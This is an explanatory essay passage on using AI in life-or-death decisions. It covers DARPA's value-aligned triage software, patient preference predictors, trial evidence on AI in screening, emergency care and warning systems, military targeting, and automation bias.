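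Researchers infer these numbers from choices in written scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) contains an early set of 62 scenarios, covering six attributes that only partly overlap with the later four. In one, a rural ambulance worker is loading a seriously injured man when she hears that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is still inside, equally badly hurt, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Taking the robber counts as high "continuing care", a preference for staying with a current patient, and unloading him counts as low. But a medic might unload him because she blames him for the shooting, rather than because she places little value on continuity. One answer can't show which motive led to the choice, so researchers need many scenarios that vary one thing at a time.

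The labels also depend on how the researchers define a trait. In another scenario, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital where an experienced medic has one inexperienced assistant. If the two work on everyone together, all six have a moderate chance of survival. If the medic takes three and leaves three to the assistant, the first three have a high chance and the others a low one. Hu and colleagues label the second plan risk-averse because they define risk aversion as preferring outcomes that vary less. Suppose moderate means 50%, high 90% and low 10%. Both plans then save three people on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 1.2 survivors under the first plan and 0.7 under the second. The label is therefore defensible, but a medic who picks the first plan because she is unwilling to leave three people with little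 chance of survival will appear in the data as someone who likes risk.

### Steering the software

The simplest way to make a language model follow a profile is to describe it in the model's instructions. Hu and colleagues tested this on several models, including Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They asked each question five times with the desired attribute in the instructions and five times with its opposite, and counted each answer given under the opposite as a vote against the option it chose. Before steering, the larger Llama 2 model picked the "high" option 49% of the time and the "low" option 51%, averaged over six attributes. After steering, it picked the intended option 83% of the time when they aimed high and 86% when they aimed low. Fairness is one of the attributes, so the same technique can make triage decisions less fair as well as more fair. Hu and colleagues acknowledge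 that malicious users could adapt it.

A later method stops the language model from making the choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, with a written reason for each score. A formula then selects the option whose scores lie closest to the target profile:

distance = √((score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …)

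Two hypothetical medics both have a merit focus of 0.2. Medic A strongly favours her own unit, with an affiliation focus of 0.9, while medic B hardly does, at 0.1. The invented scores below lead the software to opposite decisions about the same two casualties.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier from one's own unit first | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
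| Treat the soldier from another unit first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Anyone can inspect the scores and see why the software chose as it did, which is an advantage over asking a language model to decide. But in this basic form the attribute scores alone determine the choice, so a casualty's chance of survival counts only if one of the attributes represents it.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company that developed the method also used it for military triage of simulated patients, whose injuries and vital signs came from a physiology program.

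To test the software, researchers give it the same kind of scenarios as the human and compute an alignment score that compares their profiles. In DARPA's outline, the score runs from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). A high score means only that the software resembles the person, who may or may not have good judgement.

### Would medics hand over the decision?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant answered scenarios that measured the four attributes. The researchers then picked the available profiles most and least like the participant's. They showed the participant decisions by software set to each of these profiles and by a baseline version with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and chose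 which they would rather delegate to.

The aligned software matched its targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes and on four-part profiles taken from real participants. This held for different underlying language models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek.

Alignment also predicted trust, but weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the software followed one attribute and 0.23 when it followed several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much medics trusted different decision-makers. DARPA's preliminary targets were 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second. The result appears to fall short of both, although the targets used a slightly different statistic.

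The delegation result was much stronger. When forced to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, participants chose the aligned software 85% of the time. DARPA had hoped for 60% in the first phase and 85% in the second. The two results are compatible, because a small difference in trust can decide nearly every choice between two options. Someone who rates one machine 3.1 out of 5 and another 3.0 may pick the first every time without trusting either very much.

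People may not behave in an emergency as they do in a questionnaire, so the team also tested whether the profiles predicted behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move freely among casualties. The profiles predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged the wounded and how they responded to a threat. This makes it more plausible that the questionnaire measures stable habits. Personal safety is probably the hardest attribute to check this way, because participants know that a virtual gunman cannot hurt them.

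### Is a trusted copy a good decision-maker?

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust. The experiment measured only their willingness. A medic may well prefer software that reflects her priorities, but if she has a bad habit, she will probably also be reassured when the software repeats it.

The programme's reply is that these decisions have no single right answer, so there is nothing better to test against. That is fair for questions of value, since medical data cannot show whether causing a crash should affect a casualty's priority. But triage also involves many questions that do have right answers, such as whether a quiet man is bleeding internally. DARPA deliberately kept these out of the main tests by giving the software a structured description of the scene, and planned separate experiments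 on imperfect information. This makes sense for research on values, but it means a commander cannot use the 85% figure to judge how the software would perform with a loose pulse sensor.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh the system's values against its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the actions open to it. Trusting a system with every possible problem would require almost perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs. On this view, a colonel might sensibly prefer a system whose priorities differ slightly from hers but which is much better at spotting shock, even though the alignment score would rank it lower.

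The forced choice also leaves out the most obvious alternative, letting a person decide. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic account of delegation, in which people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. A medic could choose the aligned software over the baseline every time and still never want to use it. DARPA's original design addressed this by including an experienced human among the decision-makers, without telling the medics choosing between them which was which. The comparison that McVay and colleagues report has three versions of the software and no human.

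Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the second-phase target as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%, but DARPA's document defines the target as a preference over a baseline algorithm. A general who read only Kitware's version might think that medics were ready to delegate most of their decisions.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds a steerable model must first decide which attributes it is acceptable to steer by. Affiliation focus is a doubtful candidate because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, including the enemy's. Medics may disagree about how to break a tie, but treating a comrade's broken arm before an enemy's severed artery is wrong, no matter how many experts would do it. DARPA's plan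 for small units would also spread the habits of a few experts across the force, so a bias that now affects one field hospital could affect all of them.

Supporters can answer that measuring a bias at least makes it visible. Nobody knows how strongly a human medic favours her friends, whereas a commander could check the software's affiliation setting and reduce it to zero. I think this is the best argument for the technique, but once the commander changes that setting, the software no longer decides as the trusted medic would, and the commander has to defend the new priorities on their merits.

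The second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to spend it on mass-casualty triage, but Kitware describes an extension to cybersecurity and to delegation with the human off the loop. Values conflict in cybersecurity too. A defender who shuts down a hospital's network to stop a thief keeps patients' records confidential but makes them unavailable to the doctors. But researchers can attack a simulated network repeatedly and count how often the defence holds, which should make it easier to test whether the decisions are good as well as whether people like them. DARPA's web page for the programme, *In the Moment*, now describes its subject as the alignment of "super intelligence" to individual humans. That makes the accuracy of the decisions matter more, because a person would find it harder to notice such a system's mistakes.

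### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors face a related problem when a patient cannot speak for herself. Copying a person is easier to justify here, because the software would copy the patient whose life is at stake, whereas a casualty in a field hospital never agreed to the colonel's priorities. The software's prediction could also, at least in principle, be right or wrong, because many patients would have given a definite answer if anyone had asked them in time.

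Most people leave no advance directive, a document setting out the treatment they would want, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. If they become unable to decide for themselves, the decision usually falls to a surrogate, often a spouse or child. In many countries, the principle of substituted judgement requires the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate thinks something else would be better.

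Surrogates are not very good at this. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found surrogates for adults wrong in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems too strong if the review is right, since answering two-thirds of yes-or-no questions correctly is clearly better than chance.

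The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would find patterns linking these characteristics to treatment preferences. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, doctors could enter her characteristics and get an estimate of what she would want.

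Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of her demographic group. A Catholic widow of 80 may disagree with most Catholic widows of 80, and her own reasons ought to count. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Engineers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. The paper calls the result a "digital psychological twin".

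### How accurate are the predictors?

Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalised predictor, later helped to build an early prototype with different machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports how well the prototype used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The team built three models, one from demographic data, one from information that hospital records are likely to contain, and one from richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

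Language models have reached similar figures. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted people's choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing a sample of their earlier choices. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. It learns from a structured conversation about priorities such as comfort, independence and the burden on others, which may be better evidence than old emails. But if participants see the system's suggestion before they settle on an answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

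As with the Basque questionnaire, overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. If 70% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 70% of the time but wrong about every patient who would have refused. A useful predictor has to recognise people whose wishes are unusual, and language models may be weakest at this. Starke and Jox worried that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving language models richer descriptions of people has not made the models faithful to individuals.

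Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that many of these doubts call for experiments, and they cite a study in which a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. They concede that nobody can fully validate a predictor on the patients who need it. These patients cannot confirm a prediction, and they may die if doctors withhold treatment. If they recover, the illness may have changed what they want. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people who imagine being ill. A predictor that was always right in those tests could still be wrong about real patients, because about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to foresee, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

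For now, the comparison favours the software by only a few percentage points. That margin might be enough for a patient who has no relatives or friends to ask, but it is a weak reason to overrule a daughter who remembers a conversation with her mother last month.

### Accuracy and autonomy

Starke and Jox also object that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her reasons, which takes a person who knows her history. Better accuracy would not remove this objection, because a prediction can be correct, as a coin toss can, without any understanding of her reasons.

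Earp and colleagues answer that a patient's family mainly needs to know whether he would want treatment in a coma, and that knowing this helps them respect his wishes even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that a language model can point to evidence, such as a 1990 email in which the patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live in that state. His relatives could then judge how much weight to give the email.

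*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes an argument that this example supports. If a patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, doctors and relatives can use that evidence directly, and if they don't, a model trained on them has little evidence to learn from. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because a patient may have left hundreds of faint hints that no relative could collect quickly. But a search tool that finds the relevant passages would meet much of that need, and it would leave the interpretation to people who knew her and could notice if she was joking.

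Earp and colleagues see the predictor as one more source of information for families and doctors, not as the sole decision-maker. They think it might relieve surrogates who feel entirely responsible for a parent's death. But exhausted relatives might also stop asking questions once they have a percentage. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that existing proposals neglect timing, setting and relationships, and uses patients with severe brain injuries as its example. The family of a patient in intensive care may face several decisions over days as the prognosis changes, so a forecast made on the first night could soon be out of date.

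Researchers told Ars Technica in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate, though one of the researchers was taking the first steps towards a pilot in the United States. Earp and colleagues credit two of their commentators with a more modest proposal, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive while the patient is still well. She could correct the draft, discuss it with her family and sign it. The decision would then be hers, which would largely remove the objection from autonomy. This would not help a young man who has never thought about dying and arrives unconscious after a motorcycle crash, and his doctors are among those who most need to know what he would want.

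## What are the arguments for using AI in these decisions?

Most arguments for using AI in life-or-death decisions compare the software with the person who would otherwise decide, who may be tired, frightened, badly informed or far away. For example, one preference predictor was wrong about nearly a third of patients, but the patients' own partners did worse. The evidence is much better in medicine than in policing or war, because hospitals can randomly assign patients to care with or without the software and count the deaths in each group.

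### Formulas against experts

One argument is that many of these decisions depend on a prediction, that software predicts better than the people who now decide, and that better predictions save lives. Psychologists have tested the claim about prediction since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas had forecast the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to a draw.

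A formula's main advantage is that it weighs the same facts the same way every time. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that give every factor equal weight often predict outcomes better than experts, so a twenty-item questionnaire's simplicity is not in itself a reason to dismiss it.

Meehl himself raised the standard objection to relying on formulas. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The stalking that the Basque questionnaire missed in María's case was the same kind of exception. But experts see such exceptions too readily. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that people who may overrule a formula whenever they like do so too often.

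The historical record supports using formulas where there are many similar past cases with known outcomes. Such cases exist for reading breast scans, but not for assessing a building as a target in a war unlike the last one.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is probably the best test so far of AI in this kind of decision. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography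 cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. They tend to be aggressive, and radiologists missed some of them on the earlier scan.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
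| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the screening trial AusDoc reported on, researchers set out to show that using AI did not lead to over 20% more interval cancers. They met that aim, with a 95% confidence interval running from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because that range includes increases, the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, including the 12% reduction reported in AusDoc's headline.

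The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may well help. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Both kinds count towards sensitivity, so only a comparison of deaths could show how much the extra detection is worth, and the trial has not reported one.

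The case for the software is strong even without the 12% reduction in interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, in a speciality short of doctors. If the software has no effect on interval cancers, Sweden still gets the same protection and the same rate of false alarms with little more than half the reading. A radiologist also looked at every scan, so the trial supports giving the software part of the work, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so.

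### Warnings that a patient is getting worse

Some hospital trials have measured AI's effect on deaths. Nurses often notice that a patient is deteriorating before vital signs change, and check on the patient more often. A system called CONCERN looks for this pattern in nurses' records and turns it into an hourly risk score. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a year-long randomised trial with more than 60,000 patients. In the trial, patients whose care teams saw the scores had a risk of death over 35% lower than those under usual care.

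The score consists of the nurses' own worries, made visible to the rest of the team, so this remarkable result doesn't show that machines outperform nurses. The monitored patients were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, which probably contributed to their survival, so a hospital with no free intensive-care beds should expect a smaller benefit.

In another randomised trial, with 15,965 patients, software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients who were likely to die. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that 3.6% of the intervention group died within 90 days, a significantly lower share than in the comparison group.

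*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with only 39 doctors, so a few unusually attentive ones could have affected the result. Larger studies without randomisation also report lower mortality. After 11 American hospitals introduced an alert system, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk. Other improvements in the same hospitals at the time may have contributed. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 15% lower mortality across 164,761 admissions in South Korea, using software that needs only four routine vital signs.

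The benefit may be limited to the sickest patients. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, argues that complex models add almost nothing to standard scores when hospitals use them on all patients. That would make sense, because false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when the event is rare, and staff have limited attention for them.

### Language models in the emergency room

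Language models can read a patient's untidy notes and suggest a diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 79 emergency patients in Boston and asked two experienced doctors to diagnose the same patients. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which were o1's. Science published a later version, with 76 patients, in April 2026. At triage, o1 identified the correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the two doctors in 55% and 50%, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. In the earlier version, o1's lead over the better doctor fell from 11 percentage points at triage, when the least was known about the patient, to 4 by the time of admission.

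These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because o1 dates from December 2024 and current models are considerably stronger. The more serious objection is that emergency doctors also have to decide who to see first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions often matter more than the diagnosis. The model also worked from notes written by people who had seen the patient.

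Judging AI-assisted care from written notes alone can be misleading. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The academics had only the notes to go on, so they couldn't tell whether the notes described the patient accurately.

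Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A 2026 model might close more of it.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients. In pairs of patients where only one became critically ill, the software gave that patient the higher risk score about 87% of the time. In a hypothetical calculation, Ashour and El-Banna estimated that AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but cause 45 to 120 extra false alarms. Most emergency departments would accept three or four false alarms to catch one critically ill patient, if they had the staff to respond. Ashour and El-Banna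 stress that nobody has yet shown better outcomes for patients. Signs from actual use are encouraging, however. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

### Consistency

Two equally qualified people often judge the same case differently, and one person may judge it differently on different days. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements, unlike bias, which is an average error in one direction. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61, according to a 2016 article that Kahneman co-wrote. One of the Boston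 doctors was right at triage for 54% of the 79 patients and the other for 48%, so they must have differed on at least five.

The case for consistency has a simple mathematical form:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

If a patient can safely wait 30 minutes, half the nurses in a hospital might say 10 minutes and half might say 50. Their average is exactly right, so their bias is zero, but their noise is 20 and their average squared error is 400. Software that always gives 40 minutes is never right, but it has a bias of 10 and no noise, so its average squared error is 100. By this measure, the software is four times better.

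But squared error penalises a wait that is too short as heavily as one that is too long. If patients like this one come to harm after 35 minutes, the software endangers all of them, while the nurses endanger half. A hospital chain that installs the software in every branch will repeat the mistake in all of them, and a patient who seeks a second opinion at another branch will get the same answer. However, engineers who discover the error can correct it in every branch at once, which is much harder to do with several thousand nurses.

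Software is also less consistent than people tend to assume. A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) included repeatability in their tests of six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Models also disagree with one another. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models from 2025 with the decisions of doctors in Thessaloniki on 39,375 patients. The best two matched the doctors' urgency level in 61.7% of cases, and others matched it far less often. Since the doctors' own decisions were the standard, a mismatch need not be the model's mistake, but the differences between models mean that a patient's place in the queue could depend on which one the hospital uses.

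Consistency is therefore valuable when someone has checked that the system's consistent answers are good, including for unusual patients. Without that check, consistency makes errors more uniform and possibly harder to notice.

### Speed and the absent expert

One argument for using AI is speed, because a fairly good answer now can be better than an excellent one in three hours. The usual example is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a trial with 598 emergency patients in which an alert cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The system also notified a pharmacist automatically, which may explain some of the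 improvement. In a Thai hospital where patients already received antibiotics within only 50 minutes, a machine-learning alert cut the time by four minutes.

In many places, no expert is available. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child whose illness she would have missed "on any other day". An AI tool that checks her notes helped her catch it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

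In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool that ran on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers more often judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers had the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

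The result is disappointing for anyone who expected Njeri's experience to be typical. It does limited damage to the argument from scarcity, though, because the model cost only about four cents per patient. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, avoiding each failure costs about $8 in computing, excluding equipment and training. A stronger model might do better, but the benefit would still depend on an officer acting on the advice and a pharmacy having the drug.

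Disasters create the same shortage for a few hours. Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* describes the DARPA Triage Challenge, which aims to help medics sort casualties faster and more consistently when sensor readings are unreliable.

Armed forces also value speed because a commander who makes sense of intelligence first can act first. Nadibaidze and colleagues explain that analysts could need months to go through all the available drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence. Ukrainian officials credit software that speeds up this work with helping to liberate several cities. An American targeting expert said that Maven, a Pentagon system that finds potential targets, let him approve as many as 80 an hour instead of 30, which cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The time saved went into approving more targets, whereas in Sweden it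 relieved overworked radiologists. The advantage also disappears once the enemy buys similar software, and both sides then have less time for doubt. Speed is a good argument for using AI when delay itself kills, as with sepsis or a rocket already in the air, but a poor one when an army could safely wait and look again.

### Fear, anger and prejudice

People under pressure can misread information to fit what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The US Navy's investigators attributed this error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

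The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It doesn't act out of revenge, and it can record what the soldiers around it do. Arkin's argument required robots only to be better than people, not perfect. He could point to a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq, in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

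Arkin's argument depends on a machine that can tell a fighter from a frightened farmer and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Current models are far better at recognising things and reasoning about them than anything he had in 2009, but nobody has published a controlled comparison of civilian harm with and without them. A machine also lacks pity as well as anger, and it will not refuse an order to shoot prisoners unless someone has designed it to. His argument also concerns robots that act by themselves. With decision support, a frightened person can still make the wrong decision, as happened on the Vincennes, where the crew shot down a plane even though the ship's computer had the correct information.

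More accurate strikes could still kill more civilians if armies carry out more of them. Suppose software reduces the share of strikes that hit the wrong building from 10% to 6%, but the army using it goes from 30 strikes a day to 80. Wrong strikes then rise from 3 a day to nearly 5. The number of strikes therefore matters as well as the lawfulness of each one, and reports of how armies have used these systems give little reason to assume they will choose restraint.

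The more modest claim that AI can help a willing commander obey the law still holds. Nadibaidze and colleagues list uses such as warning civilians to leave a danger zone, estimating the damage to a power plant and planning landmine clearance. Ukraine already uses Palantir software for this last task.

AI systems have learned some human prejudices, but they can be tested for them more thoroughly than people can. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired real emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. The researchers asked language models whom to treat first, then changed one detail. Across 221,556 tests, a single stigmatising detail in the record moved some of the patients who were about to deteriorate down the queue.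 Nurses may well do the same, but testing a nurse that many times would be impractical. A hospital can run these tests on software before buying it, and reject it if it fails.

### Does refusing AI have victims too?

If a system would save lives, the people who die without it are victims of the decision not to use it. Herwin Meerveld and colleagues put the military version into the title of a 2023 paper, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

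1. A death that results from refusing the system matters as much as one that results from using it.
2. Fewer people would die if the staff who have to use the system had it than if they did not.
3. No other use of the same money and effort, such as hiring more nurses, would save more lives.
4. Using the system does not wrong anyone so seriously that the lives saved cannot justify it.

The claims about the number of deaths and the alternatives are empirical, so a trial can test them, while the other two are moral. The Kenyan and Nigerian studies show how much can go wrong between good advice and a healthier patient, yet people who defend AI often go straight from proving that a model is accurate to concluding that it should be used.

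Many people will object to treating all deaths alike. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 very sick patients, 230 would die under ordinary care and 190 with an alert system. The 190 include ten who would have lived without the system, because a low score led staff to focus elsewhere. The system has therefore saved fifty people and led to the deaths of ten others. The families of the ten can point to the score and sue. The fifty do not know that the system saved them, and if the hospital had refused it, their families would not have known that it could have prevented their deaths.

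Before anyone fell ill, all 1,000 people, including those who turned out to be unlucky, had reason to prefer a 19% risk of death to a 23% risk. Where the same people share the risks and the benefits, I think this sufficiently answers the objection that the hospital would kill the ten but only fail to save the fifty. The answer is weaker when the harm falls mostly on one group, such as patients with a stigmatising label in their records, who might have been safer with the old system.

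Uncertainty about the number of deaths is a reason to find out quickly, since waiting can also do harm. The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. Hospitals can shorten the wait by introducing a system in stages, as the South Korean hospitals did, and using those still without it as a comparison.

The argument based on shared risk mostly fails in war. A commander who says that AI will save lives may be thinking of her own soldiers, while the people who bear the risk of a wrong target live on the other side of the front. They did not choose the system and would not gain from their enemy winning faster, unless that also spared them. For the argument to work, someone would have to show that the system reduces deaths among them too.

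## Why do people rely too much on machine advice?

A hospital alert can save a patient only if someone acts on it, but a nurse who has learned to act on good alerts will probably act on some bad ones too. Psychologists began to study this problem in aviation in the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the monitoring of an airliner's instruments.

### Errors in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the idea of automation bias, distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt, often despite other evidence.

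In a 1999 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that warned them when a gauge needed attention, while the rest watched the gauges by themselves. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, even though the gauges worked perfectly for everyone. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Professional pilots made the same mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study, pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

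In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They distinguished complacency, in which people stop watching the machine, from bias, in which they accept its advice without checking. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by the way people divide their attention. A pilot with time to watch only three things out of four will neglect the one that seems to need no attention. This is usually sensible, which may be why Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem among experts as well as beginners, and why practice alone did not cure it.

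### Attention and the cost of checking

Doctors who read scans also look less carefully at areas the AI hasn't marked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study that tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

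This result is compatible with the Swedish trial in which AI helped radiologists find more cancers. Suppose AI flags 80 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 60 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, or 74 in all. With it, they find 76 of the flagged cancers but only 8 of the rest, or 84 in all. They find ten more cancers overall but miss six that they would have found alone. AI can therefore improve results on average while making them worse for some group of patients.

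Checking also costs time, and most checks find nothing. A check is worth making when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

If the advice is right 99% of the time, and a five-minute check reveals half of the errors, a doctor must make 200 checks on average to find one error. That takes almost 17 hours. It may be worth the time if the error would have killed someone, but the doctor has to find five minutes for every case and sees a benefit in only one of 200.

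Better software makes over-reliance worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors may still fall as software improves, but people become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

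Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but a doctor checking a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning the software was supposed to save her. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has tested it directly.

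### Anchors and explanations

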